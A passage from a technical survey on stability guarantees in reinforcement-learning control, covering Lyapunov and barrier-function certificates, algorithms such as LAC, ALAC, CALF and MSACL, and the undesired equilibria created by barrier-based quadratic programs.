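where x₁ to x_M are the next M states after x. The weights w may depend on x. They are never negative, and their average is at least 1. If V were at least V(x) at all M of these states, the left side would be at least V(x) too. So V must be lower than V(x) at one or more of them, and from there the argument starts again. V therefore falls along a sequence of states at most M steps apart, and the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop limits how far the state can stray in between. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

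The overshooting system from earlier sections, xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = 0.9 yₜ, shows how much this relaxes the condition. Let V = x² + y². From x = 0, y = 1, V rises from 1 to 1.81 in one step and doesn't drop below 1 until step 35, so V is not a Lyapunov function. But with M = 35 and all the weight on the last step, V meets the relaxed condition from every starting state. Some other quadratic function does decrease at every step, but one would have to find it.

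Long and colleagues build V from the policy's value function, which the learning algorithm has usually estimated already. Without discounting, the value function would fall at every step by exactly that step's cost. Discounting changes this, so they add a correction to compensate.

For linear systems the correction is a quadratic function of the state. In the earlier example, x′ = 2x + u, the optimal policy is stable for every γ above 1/3. A published one-step condition with this correction proves stability only above 0.81. With two steps and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, the threshold drops to 0.62, and it approaches 1/3 as M increases. The condition of de Brusse and colleagues gives exactly 1/3 for this system, so the linear case is useful mostly as a guide to nonlinear ones.

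For nonlinear systems the correction is a neural network φ, and a second network chooses the weights. With J for the learned value function, the candidate is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²

This Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, whatever the networks output, so training only has to make it decrease along the closed-loop system's trajectories. The policy stays fixed during training.

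Long and colleagues tested policies from three standard learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, on two swing-up tasks. With M = 15, the condition held for all three policies at all 10,000 sampled states of the pendulum. With M = 20, it held for the SAC and TD-MPC policies at all 1,000,000 sampled states of the cart and pole. The PPO policy could not be certified on the cart and pole because it failed to stabilise the system from some starting states.

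These figures come from sampled states, so they do not prove anything about the states in between. The tests also left out a ball around the equilibrium, because learned policies often settle near the equilibrium instead of at it. The ball's radius was 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole. Even a proof for every state outside the ball would show only that the system keeps returning to the ball.

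For a full proof, Long and colleagues trained small controllers together with their Lyapunov functions and checked them with α,β-CROWN, a program that verifies neural networks. It computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box of states. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the Lyapunov function decreases throughout the box, the program splits the box and computes bounds for each part. Unlike a uniform grid, it can therefore use large boxes where the function decreases a lot and small ones where it decreases only a little. The table gives the volume of the certified region for different values of M. The last column gives the volume at M = 3 divided by the volume of the whole domain examined.

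| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Share of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 16% |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66% |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4% |

The relaxed condition more than doubled the certified region for the pendulum but enlarged it by only about 10% for the other two systems, and verification took longer. All the controllers had just eight units per layer. Long and colleagues fixed the weights w in advance because verifying learned weights was too demanding.

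When M is greater than 1, the certified region need not be forward invariant, so the state may leave it for a few steps before returning. This matters if the region's boundary is also a safety limit.

The proof depends on the simulator's equations of motion, advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds. It does not apply to a real quadrotor that is heavier than the simulated one, and Long and colleagues do not calculate how large a discrepancy it would allow.

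### Stability as the constraint

The Lagrangian method, which safe reinforcement learning uses to keep costs within budget, can also enforce stability if the constraint is chosen for that purpose. Lale, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *KCRL*, which is short for Krasovskii-constrained reinforcement learning, remark that neither safety nor stability implies the other. Their algorithm minimises a discounted cost subject to

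GᵀSG − S ≺ 0 at every state x

Here G is the Jacobian of the closed loop, the matrix of rates at which the next state changes with the current one. S is a fixed positive definite matrix, and "≺ 0" means that the left side is negative definite. If the state is a single number, the condition is |G| < 1. The closed loop xₜ₊₁ = 1.02 xₜ violates this condition no matter how low its discounted cost is.

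The proof uses a Lyapunov function of a form due to Krasovskii,

V(x) = (x − f(x))ᵀ S (x − f(x))

which measures the length of the step that the closed loop is about to take. For a single state variable, the next step is at most as long as the present one times the largest |G| on the way. If |G| stays below 1, the steps get shorter and shorter, and the state settles at an equilibrium. The constraint does not determine where that equilibrium is. For example, x′ = 0.5x + 10 satisfies it and settles at 20, so the cost has to put the equilibrium in the right place.

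As in the Lagrangian method for a CMDP, a multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint. Here the violation is the worst one over a set of check points spread across the state space, whereas a CMDP averages over runs. Lale and colleagues' algorithm learns a model of the dynamics from the system's trajectories instead of assuming that the dynamics are known. It tightens the constraint by two margins, one for errors in the estimated Jacobian and one for the gaps between check points. As with the grid, the number of check points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

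The algorithm provably finds a stabilising policy after a finite number of time steps. Up to logarithmic factors, this number scales with the inverse sixth power of the margin that remains after allowing for the gaps, so halving the margin multiplies the number of steps by about 64. The paper's main text contains no experiments.

This guarantee assumes that some policy of the chosen form satisfies the condition at every state with a margin. Lale and colleagues give network congestion control and power systems as examples where this holds. The assumption is strong because the condition forces any two trajectories to approach each other, which is impossible if the closed loop has two equilibria. A pendulum policy that treats 0 and 360 degrees alike has an equilibrium at both, so it cannot meet the condition over that range. If no suitable policy exists, the constrained problem has no solution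 and the algorithm yields no certificate. The theorem also assumes that the policy search converges and that the initial policy keeps the state bounded.

### Verified neural controllers in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the six-variable quadrotor as a test case, in a benchmark on the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for flight in a vertical plane. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network to make the problem easier to verify. A proof therefore applies to this network, and extending it to the quadrotor would require a bound on the difference between the two. Each problem covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which leaves out the neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

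*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the gap between model and reality by designing controllers that remain stabilising under any disturbance up to a specified size, which may vary with the state. Its verification program splits the state space into boxes and runs on graphics processors, and the paper reports simulations of six systems. The computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become intractable.

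*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses a condition related to Krasovskii's, under which the distance between trajectories shrinks. It trains the controller and the measure of that distance together. It relies on guaranteed but looser bounds on what the networks compute, because exact verification is difficult to scale to large state spaces and deep networks. Looser bounds are quicker to calculate but can fail to certify a stable controller. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) assumes known dynamics but still describes training a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and then proving the result, as challenging.

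## Can stability be guaranteed from data alone?

Data alone cannot prove stability, because a finite set of measurements does not determine how the system behaves at unmeasured states. Suppose a closed loop follows x′ = 0.9x everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.5001, where x′ = x. A run that enters this gap stays there forever. Only about one in 1,000 starting states between 0 and 1 leads into the gap, so 20 runs from random starts would all miss it 98% of the time.

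Model-based methods rule out such gaps by assuming, for example, that nearby states have nearby next states. Model-free reinforcement learning methods learn directly from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a cost and the state that followed, without trying to predict the next state. Several are nevertheless claimed to guarantee stability.

### One inequality instead of infinitely many

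*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the basis for many of these methods. It checks only that the Lyapunov function decreases on average, whereas Lyapunov's theorem requires a decrease at every state.

In their set-up, the cost c(x) is the expected distance from the equilibrium after the next step. If the task is to follow a moving target, it is the expected distance from the target, measured only over the state components that should follow it. The closed loop is stable in mean cost if E[c(xₜ)] tends to zero from every starting state with c(x₀) ≤ b, for some constant b. This is close to mean-square stability and, like it, is only a convergence condition.

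The theorem says that the closed loop is stable in mean cost if there are a function L and positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that

α₁ c(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ α₂ c(x) in every state x, and

E_μ[ L(x′) − L(x) ] ≤ −α₃ E_μ[ c(x) ]

where E_μ is the average over the sampling distribution μ. This distribution gives the share of time that the closed loop spends in each part of the state space over an infinitely long run. The theorem also assumes that every state with c(x) ≤ b has some chance of being a starting state, and that the closed loop is ergodic. Ergodic here means that the distribution of the state tends to the same limit from every start.

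To prove the theorem, Han and colleagues add up the changes in L over N steps. The intermediate terms cancel, so the average change is (E[L(x_N)] − E[L(x₀)])/N. Since L is never negative, this is at least −E[L(x₀)]/N, which tends to zero as N grows. The inequality then implies that the long-run expected cost, averaged over starting states, is zero. Every starting state in the set has some chance of occurring, so a positive long-run cost from any of them would make this average positive.

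### What the theorem adds

Under ergodicity, μ is a stationary distribution, so if the state has this distribution now, it has the same distribution one step later. The average of L(x′) therefore equals the average of L(x), as long as both are finite. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so the inequality can hold only if E_μ[c(x)] is zero. Conversely, if E_μ[c(x)] is zero, the inequality holds for L = c and any α₃.

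The inequality is thus equivalent to saying that the long-run expected cost is zero, which is nearly the theorem's conclusion. The choice of L makes no difference, because either every permitted L satisfies the inequality or none does. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) extends the theorem to systems of several interacting parts, and its proof also derives an expected cost of zero under the stationary distribution.

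The earlier example of a pole that can only turn clockwise passes this test because the pole reaches upright from every start, even though upright is not Lyapunov stable. The earlier noisy system, xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + wₜ, recovers well from disturbances but fails the test for every α₃, because noise keeps its long-run cost above zero.

Ergodicity is a strong assumption. A state that diverges to infinity has no limiting distribution, and in a closed loop with two attracting equilibria, the limiting distribution can depend on the initial state. The assumption therefore excludes many kinds of instability before the inequality is applied. It also concerns the closed loop under the learned policy, so one cannot confirm it before training, or from finite data afterwards.

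Another flaw in the published proof is that it assumes a single upper bound M on the probability density of the state at all times. If a one-dimensional state has a density of at most M, its expected distance from zero is at least 1/(4M), so the state cannot converge to zero in mean. Arguing directly from stationarity avoids the density bound, at least for bounded costs, but makes it clear that the inequality restates the conclusion.

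A more informative theorem results from leaving out the limit. Suppose that the inequality holds for the average over the first N steps, for every N and with the same α₃. Multiplying by N gives

α₃ ( E[c(x₀)] + … + E[c(x_N₋₁)] ) ≤ E[L(x₀)] − E[L(x_N)] ≤ E[L(x₀)]

The expected total undiscounted cost then stays bounded however long the run, so E[c(xₜ)] tends to zero. This argument needs neither ergodicity nor a stationary distribution. In the original theorem, dividing by N and letting N go to infinity discards this bound on the total.

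### What the algorithm enforces

The algorithm, the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic L_c(x, a) estimates a candidate for L from the state x and action a. The critic's output is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. Han and colleagues use two candidates: the discounted future cost, with γ = 0.995, and the undiscounted cost over a short horizon, usually five steps.

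The actor has no separate reward to maximise. It must satisfy

E_D[ L_c(x′, a′) − L_c(x, a) + α₃ c ] ≤ 0

where a′ is its own action in the next state and D is a store of past transitions. A second constraint keeps the actions somewhat random so that the agent explores. As in the Lagrangian method, a multiplier enforces the inequality, and it falls while the policy satisfies it.

The average over D differs from the average over μ in the theorem. D contains finite episodes, many of them from earlier policies, so it includes the early steps, when the cost is still falling. That makes the inequality possible to satisfy, but it also means the theorem doesn't apply.

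Only the first of the three terms depends on the actor's weights. Each update therefore lowers the critic's value at the next state, much as an ordinary actor-critic algorithm does when minimising a cost. The inequality affects only the multiplier, which sets the weight given to lowering this value relative to encouraging randomness.

All the published experiments use α₃ = 1. If the critic gave the exact discounted cost of the current policy, it would satisfy L_c(x, a) = c + γ E[L_c(x′, a′)], and the left side of the constraint would be

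(1 − γ) E[L_c(x′, a′)]

This is never negative, and it is zero only if there is no future cost. For the short-horizon candidate, the left side would be the expected cost just beyond the horizon. In both cases the constraint requires the policy to eliminate future cost, which is a reasonable training objective.

In their appendix, however, Han and colleagues take the multiplier's fall to zero in every training run as a sign that the stability guarantee is valid. An exact critic for the current policy could never make the left side negative, so the fall must have another cause. The critic may be inaccurate, or the new policy may do better than the old actions in D. The formula printed for the discounted candidate also uses the highest-cost next action instead of the policy's own, so the left side can become negative as soon as the policy avoids the worst action. None of these causes implies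 that the closed loop is stable.

### The experiments with LAC

Han and colleagues tested LAC on seven simulated tasks. Five involve machines: the cart and pole, a robot arm that reaches for a point, and three walking or swimming robots that must move at 1 metre per second. The other two involve networks of genes that repress one another. Without control, their protein concentrations oscillate, and the controller must make one concentration follow a reference signal.

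The main baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a similar algorithm without the stability condition. The other baselines were SPPO, which Han and colleagues adapted from a method by Chow and colleagues, and a classical linear controller for the cart and pole. They trained each learning algorithm ten times on each task.

LAC and SAC reached similar costs on the cart and pole, the arm, the cheetah and the swimmer. SAC sometimes failed to learn the task on the gene networks, and it learned a worse policy than LAC on the four-legged Minitaur robot. In tests from 20 random starting states in each gene network, every run under LAC converged to the reference, while runs under SAC diverged in one network and kept oscillating around the reference in the other.

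The disturbance tests are the closest to what a control engineer means by stability. On the cart and pole, an impulse of 80 to 150 units of force hit the cart every 20 seconds, while the controller could apply at most 20 units. Over 100 trials at each strength, the pole fell less often under LAC than under SAC or the linear controller. LAC also performed better when the pole's length changed. On the cheetah, LAC and SAC both withstood small disturbances, and LAC did better against large ones. On the arm, there was little difference.

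These comparisons favour SAC in one respect, because Han and colleagues excluded the SAC policies that failed in training. SPPO could hardly withstand any disturbance. Han and colleagues note that the original method "is not aimed at providing stability guarantee".

For the three moving robots, the cost is the squared difference between the forward speed and the target speed, so even a cost of zero would not constrain the robot's posture. On the cart and pole, candidates L with horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps and an infinite horizon all led to similar costs, but the pole fell more often after an impulse as the horizon grew. The theorem does not predict this, because it does not distinguish between permitted choices of L.

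The experiments support LAC as a way to train robust controllers, but they do not test the theorem. *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) nevertheless adopts LAC for a tracking task on the grounds that LAC "has been proved to be able to learn policies with guaranteed stability".

### How much a finite sample can show

An inequality that holds over a finite episode may fail later. In the earlier system, x halves at every step while y grows by 10%, with cost x² + y² and L = 2(x² + y²). From x = 1 and y = 0.001, L falls by 1.97 over 50 steps while the costs add up to 1.40, so the inequality holds for these episodes with α₃ = 1. By step 100, y has reached 13.8 and is still growing.

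Han and colleagues (2026) address the gap between infinite and finite data with a new theorem that gives a probability of mean-square stability. This probability rises with the number and length of the sampled trajectories and approaches 1. They also derive a learning algorithm, L-REINFORCE, from the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and list its settings as 20 trajectories of 250 steps.

A given closed loop is either stable or not, so the probability in a stability guarantee describes how often a sample of this size would lead to the right conclusion. If a policy fails in one run out of twenty, the chance that 20 independent runs all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It takes 59 successful independent runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Longer runs reveal slower failures, but any claim about all later time requires an assumption linking later behaviour to the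 sampled behaviour.

*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) gives two error bounds for a related inequality. The first limits the error from using episodes of T steps instead of infinite ones, and shrinks like T^(q−1) for some constant q between 0 and 1. The second limits the error from using only M episodes. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and mid-range values of 0.5 for the method's two parameters, the second bound requires about 30,000 episodes to estimate the average change in L to within 1 with 95% probability. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but the paper's evaluation uses only five test episodes for each of five training runs.

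### A stricter condition: the adaptive Lyapunov actor-critic

The 2023 paper also criticises LAC's condition as too loose to guide learning, because it doesn't distinguish a policy that converges quickly from one that converges slowly. Its own algorithm, the adaptive Lyapunov actor-critic (ALAC), uses the discounted future cost as L and requires

E_μ[ L(x′) − L(x) ] ≤ −k E_μ[ L(x) − λ L(x′) ]

where k and λ are positive numbers that change during training. The theorem again takes the average over the stationary distribution. The left side is therefore zero, and since λ is below 1, the inequality holds only if the average of L is zero.

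As the policy comes to satisfy the constraint, the algorithm raises k towards 1 and lowers λ towards 0. In this limit the two terms in L(x) cancel and the constraint becomes E[L(x′)] ≤ 0, which no policy can satisfy while any future cost remains. ALAC therefore shifts gradually from requiring a decrease in cost to minimising it.

ALAC had the lowest cost on seven of ten simulated tasks, against six baselines that included LAC and a version of SAC. Much of its advantage over LAC depends on the value of LAC's α₃. On the cheetah task, ALAC's cost was 1.7 and LAC's was 119.5, but a larger α₃ reduced LAC's cost to 1.8. ALAC also violated its stability constraint less than the tuned LAC on many tasks. When the cheetah's target speed changed by 20% after training, ALAC remained far better than SAC, but SAC was slightly better on a circle-following task.

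The paper also plots the states near the end of each episode and treats convergence to either a point or a circle as a stable pattern. Convergence to a circle is desirable for a robot with a repetitive gait, but it isn't convergence to an equilibrium. All the tests were in simulation.

### A fallback that already stabilises: CALF

*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) proves stability for the system as it runs, including during learning. The guarantee requires the designer to supply a fallback policy that already brings the state to the goal region from every starting state.

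At each step, CALF tries to update its critic so that three conditions hold at the current state and action:

- the critic's value is at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the origin;
- it is at most a larger multiple of that squared distance;
- it is lower by at least a fixed amount ν > 0 than the value at the last successful update.

If an update succeeds, the agent takes the action its critic rates best. If the update fails, the agent keeps the old critic and takes the fallback policy's action.

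The stored value starts out finite, falls by at least ν at every success and never becomes negative, so the critic can succeed only a finite number of times. With a starting value of 100 and ν = 0.1, for example, it can succeed at most 1,000 times. After the last success only the fallback acts, and it brings the state to the goal however badly the critic has learned.

The theorem applies to the closed loop of a deterministic system, but the learned part contributes nothing to the eventual convergence. If the fallback also keeps overshoot within bounds, so does CALF, although its bound may be larger. The agent uses no model, but someone must still show that the fallback stabilises the system, which usually requires a model. In the experiment by Osinenko and colleagues, the fallback comes from the equations of motion of a wheeled robot.

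The simulated robot had 30 seconds to come within 0.2 metres of a target. A patch near its path limited its speed to 1 centimetre per second. The fallback did not account for the patch and drove into it, while CALF learned to go round it. Over 25 repetitions, CALF always reached the target and had a lower cost than the fallback. SARSA, a standard algorithm that resembles CALF without the conditions and the fallback, never reached the target, and a modified version reached it only sometimes. A controller that used a model to plan 15 steps ahead had the lowest cost. Learning improved the route here, but the guarantee of arrival came from the fallback.

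### Learning from several steps at once: MSACL

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, aim for exponential stability, which requires the distance from the equilibrium to stay below a bound that shrinks by a fixed factor per step. They argue that methods such as LAC learn inaccurate Lyapunov functions because they look only one step ahead. The condition behind their method holds at each state instead of on average:

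α₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂‖x‖² and V(x′) ≤ (1 − α₃) V(x)

Applying the second inequality t times and using the first gives

‖xₜ‖ ≤ √(α₂/α₁) · (1 − α₃)^(t/2) · ‖x₀‖

If the inequalities hold along every trajectory, then with the chosen values of 1, 2 and 0.15 for the three constants, the state is never more than 1.41 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start, and this bound halves about every 8.5 steps. The result is a classical theorem, and the bound is a much stronger condition than stability in mean cost. However, the training method does not establish that the inequalities hold along every trajectory.

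MSACL stores short sequences of typically 20 consecutive transitions. It labels each later state in a sequence positive if its distance from the equilibrium satisfies the bound relative to the first state, and negative otherwise. Training pushes V to satisfy the required decrease for positive states and to violate it for negative ones. V therefore learns which observed movements lead towards the equilibrium. The policy receives a bonus for movements that lower V quickly, in addition to its ordinary reward.

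With the fixed constants, MSACL can mislabel states of a stable system. The overshooting system from earlier sections is exponentially stable, but its distance from equilibrium grows to almost four times its starting value before it shrinks. MSACL would label the states during that growth negative.

Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on six simulated tasks, chose the run with the highest reward and tested it from 100 starting states. The table shows how many test runs came within 0.01 of the target. POLYC is another algorithm that learns a Lyapunov function, and SAC and PPO have no stability condition.

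| Task | MSACL | LAC | POLYC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 98% | 78% | 69% | 74% | 0% |
| Ducted fan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Two-link robot arm | 100% | 100% | 60% | 67% | 48% |
| Car following a path | 99% | 17% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LAC has a theorem that guarantees convergence, but its results vary widely. It matched MSACL on three tasks but brought the car to its path in only 17% of runs, far fewer than SAC did. With LAC, the quadrotor came within 0.2 of its path in every run but never within 0.1.

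A controller can also come close to its target without staying there. MSACL's quadrotor first came within 0.01 of its path after about 50 steps on average, but was that close for only about 620 of the remaining 950 steps, though it stayed within 0.1. The length of the stored sequences also mattered. With 5 steps instead of 20, the quadrotor never came within even 0.2 of its path.

Zhang and colleagues write that MSACL "lacks formal theoretical guarantees for system stability" and describe the learned V as an empirical approximation. They propose combining MSACL with formal verification in future work.

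### From a training signal to a proof

LAC, ALAC and MSACL use a stability condition as a training signal. It influences which policy the algorithm finds, and the experiments suggest it often helps. A stability proof, however, has to apply to the trained policy and cover every state in a region, as the verified certificates in the previous section do.

Fresh data can support a weaker, statistical statement. If a fixed candidate Lyapunov function decreases at all of 3,000 randomly chosen states, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails to decrease at less than 0.1% of the states. A trajectory may still pass through one of those states. In the example at the start, the gap between 0.5 and 0.5001 makes up 0.01% of the states between 0 and 1, so a test of 3,000 states would miss it 74% of the time.

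A bound on how sharply the next state can change would rule out this gap, since the next state jumps from 0.45 to 0.5 at its edge. But the bound has to come from knowledge of the system, because an estimate from the same 3,000 samples would usually miss the jump too.

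## What happens when stability and state constraints are required together?

The two requirements can call for different actions in the same state, and the controller then has to violate one of them. For example, a delivery robot may have to return to its charging point and settle there without hitting anyone on the way. Settling at the charger is the stability requirement, and avoiding people is the state constraint. A cost budget guarantees neither, and a stability proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid people.

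### Attraction to the permitted region

Control theorists have criticised cost budgets most directly in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems* (2020), a preprint that Han, Tian and colleagues (2021) later published in *Automatica*. They object that the Lyapunov-based CMDP methods of Chow and colleagues only keep the cumulative cost below a threshold. These methods do not draw the state towards the permitted region, so a slight disturbance may cause violations.

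Suppose an agent in the Point-Circle task drives 0.001 inside the edge of its strip, and its policy never corrects its sideways position. Its constraint cost is zero, so it meets any budget. A sideways push of 0.002 then puts it outside the strip, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. *Model Free Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantee* (Tian, 2019), a master's thesis that preceded the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car near pedestrians, which should be able to recover in time even if something pushes it to the edge of the danger zone.

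Han and colleagues therefore apply uniform ultimate boundedness (UUB) to the constraint function d(x) instead of the state. From every start in some region, there must be a step T after which

E[d(xₜ)] ≤ b for all t ≥ T

where b is a fixed bound. This limits the expected cost at each late step separately.

Tian explains the classical argument for UUB using a positive function L and two levels, one low and one high. If L decreases along the closed loop wherever it lies between the two levels, a run that starts below the high level reaches the low level in finite time and stays below it. This works for continuous motion, but a system that moves in steps could jump back above the low level, so the proof must also rule out such jumps.

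The theorem of Han and colleagues replaces the check at every state with an average over the states the closed loop visits, so it needs no model. The function L must lie between two fixed multiples of d, and it must decrease on average while d is above the bound. Like the theorem behind the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), this one assumes that the state distribution converges, so the doubts about LAC's guarantee apply here too.

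Suppose, for example, that d is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, with b = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. UUB then allows at most 5% of runs to be in violation at any given step after T. It excludes a policy that obeys the limit through step 298 and breaks it in every run at every later step. The corresponding discounted budget of 5 allows this policy, because its discounted violations sum to less than 5.

UUB allows any behavior before step T. A policy that breaks the limit for the first 100 steps and never again is UUB, but its discounted cost is 63. Neither condition implies the other. The UUB bound is also an expectation, so the same 5% of runs could violate the limit forever.

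This kind of UUB also does not bring the state to an equilibrium. Because L lies between multiples of d, it is zero wherever d is zero, so it has the same value at every permitted state. The point circling an unstable centre in the earlier examples meets the condition even with b = 0. If their assumptions hold, Han and colleagues guarantee only a return to the permitted set.

Han and colleagues give two algorithms. LSAC is off-policy and learns from stored transitions, many of them from earlier policies. LCPO is on-policy and uses only data from the current policy. They claim UUB both during learning and at convergence.

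### Do the experiments support the criticism?

Han and colleagues tested their algorithms on five simulated tasks: a cart and pole, a point that follows a circle, a cheetah and an ant with speed limits, and a quadrotor with an altitude limit. The cart and pole is the most informative because the target position lies outside the permitted stretch of track, so stabilizing the cart there would violate the constraint. The best the agent can do is hold the cart near the edge of the permitted stretch, where even a small push could move it past the limit.

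Han and colleagues report that their method maintained safety better than existing reinforcement learning algorithms. In what they call a qualitative evaluation of stability, they also disturbed the trained policies and found "impressive resilience". They give the recovery rates only as plotted curves.

The criticism of CMDP methods is logically correct. One policy that meets its budget but fails after a slight push is enough to prove it, and the agent at the edge of the strip follows such a policy. It is harder to tell whether missing attraction is the main reason the other algorithms broke their limits, because an agent's distance from the limit also matters.

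The table compares three closed loops in which a state x must stay below 1 while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 pushes it at every step. Each loop starts at the value it is meant to hold.

| Closed loop | Attraction | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 0.5, never corrects a deviation | None | About 30% of runs cross the limit within 100 steps |
| Holds 0.5, removes 10% of the deviation per step | Yes | Fewer than 0.1% of runs cross the limit within 100 steps |
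| Holds 0.95, removes 10% of the deviation per step | Yes | About a third of all steps, once the state has settled into its random fluctuation |

The first two closed loops aim for the same point, and attraction makes a great difference between them. The third has attraction but does far worse than the first over 100 steps, because it aims too close to the limit. A comparison between two learning algorithms mixes the effects of attraction and distance from the limit. An algorithm with a stricter constraint may stay further from the limit and so withstand more disturbance, even if its attraction is no better. To separate the two effects, one would have to compare policies that keep the same average distance from the limit, or displace the state by a known amount and measure how fast it returns.

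The example also shows that UUB keeps violations from persisting but does not prevent them. The UUB theorem guarantees attraction only above the bound, so under some policies the state may settle just inside the limit, cross it after every small disturbance, and return each time.

### Staying inside at every step

Preventing all violations requires the permitted set to be forward invariant, meaning that no run that starts inside it ever leaves. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023) point out in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* that this is stricter than a limit on expected cost because it applies at every step.

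The usual tool is a barrier function h, which is zero or positive at permitted states and negative at forbidden ones. For a car approaching a wall, h could be the distance that remains. In discrete time, the barrier condition is

h(x′) ≥ (1 − k) h(x)

for some k between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it won't be negative at the next step either, and so on for ever. The constant k determines how boldly the system may approach the limit. With k = 0.1, a car 10 metres from the wall may move at most 1 metre closer in the next step, and a car 1 metre away at most 10 centimetres. If some action satisfies the condition at every permitted state, h is a control barrier function. A control Lyapunov function is its counterpart for stability: at every state except the equilibrium, some action makes it decrease.

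If the constraint cost is 1 outside the permitted set and 0 inside, a policy that always meets the barrier condition has D(x) = 0 at every permitted state. It therefore satisfies any budget from any permitted start, without discounting or averaging. But meeting the barrier condition does not guarantee stability. For the circling point, if h is 2 minus the distance from the centre and k = 0.5, the condition holds throughout the disc even though the centre is unstable.

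A stability proof supplies forward invariant sets, since a run that starts in a sublevel set of the Lyapunov function never leaves it. But the function determines the shape of these sets, which may not match the shape of the free space. The largest sublevel set that fits between the walls may therefore cover only a small part of that space.

Using the barrier condition to choose an action requires predicting the next state, which requires a model. Kushwaha and Biron describe a common arrangement in which an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action and a second step corrects it to satisfy the barrier condition. Such a filter can keep the state inside the permitted set even while the agent is learning. But it only rules out forbidden actions, so whether the agent ever settles depends on the actions that remain. Zhao and colleagues note that filters can also make the motion jerky.

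### When the two conditions clash

In a hypothetical example, a cart on a straight track starts at 3 and has its goal at 0, but the stretch between 1 and 2 is blocked. The cart can move at most 0.5 per step. The barrier function is h(x) = x − 2 with k = 0.5, and the distance to the goal must shrink by at least 10% per step.

At x = 3, the barrier condition requires the next position to be at least 2.5, and the Lyapunov condition requires it to be at most 2.7, so a move to 2.6 satisfies both. At x = 2.2, the next position must be at least 2.1 and at most 1.98, so no action satisfies both. The conditions conflict whenever x is below 2.5. If the barrier condition takes priority and the cart always moves as close to the goal as that condition allows, it approaches the wall at x = 2, which is now an equilibrium of the closed loop.

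This cart has no path to its goal, so no controller could do better. But a controller can also fail to reach the goal when a path exists. Control engineers often combine the two conditions in a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that the controller solves at every moment. The program selects the smallest control input that satisfies the barrier condition and makes the Lyapunov function V decrease at a required rate. Sometimes no input can do both, so the program allows V to miss that rate, with a penalty, but always enforces the barrier condition.

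Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that this controller can create equilibria away from the goal, and that some of them attract nearby states. In their example, the controller sets the velocity of a point in the plane. The goal is at (0, 0), a round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3), and the Lyapunov function is

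V(x, y) = 3x² + 0.5y²

The point would reach the goal from anywhere if there were no obstacle, but with the obstacle some runs end at (0, 4.5), on the far side. V is about 10.1 there. Any path round the obstacle has to cross the height y = 3.6, where the obstacle extends to about 1.37 on either side, so V is at least 12.15 at the crossing. V would have to rise by a fifth before it could fall again, and nothing in the controller makes the point take such a path.

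Starting far from the obstacle may not help. Reis and colleagues show a run from (4, 4) that ends at the same place. This V falls fastest when the point moves sideways, so the point first heads for the line x = 0 and then moves down to the top of the obstacle.

The unwanted equilibrium attracts nearby states if V curves more sharply there than the obstacle does, in a sense the theorem makes precise. For V = 0.5x² + 0.5y², the equilibrium still exists but is unstable. A state gets stuck only if it starts exactly above the obstacle, and any slight sideways push frees it.

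A robot trapped at (0, 4.5) would fully satisfy a cost constraint, because it never touches the obstacle. It is also asymptotically stable, but at the wrong point. A stability check therefore has to include the location of the equilibrium.

Reis and colleagues propose rotating V about the goal while the system runs, so that near the obstacle V and the barrier function never line up in the way that produces an equilibrium. They prove that the permitted set stays forward invariant and that no equilibrium remains on its boundary. In their simulations, the runs that had become stuck now reach the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, modify the quadratic program instead. Their version removes all unwanted equilibria inside the permitted set and one type on its boundary, and makes the goal locally asymptotically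 stable. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) continues the work on which unwanted equilibria are stable.

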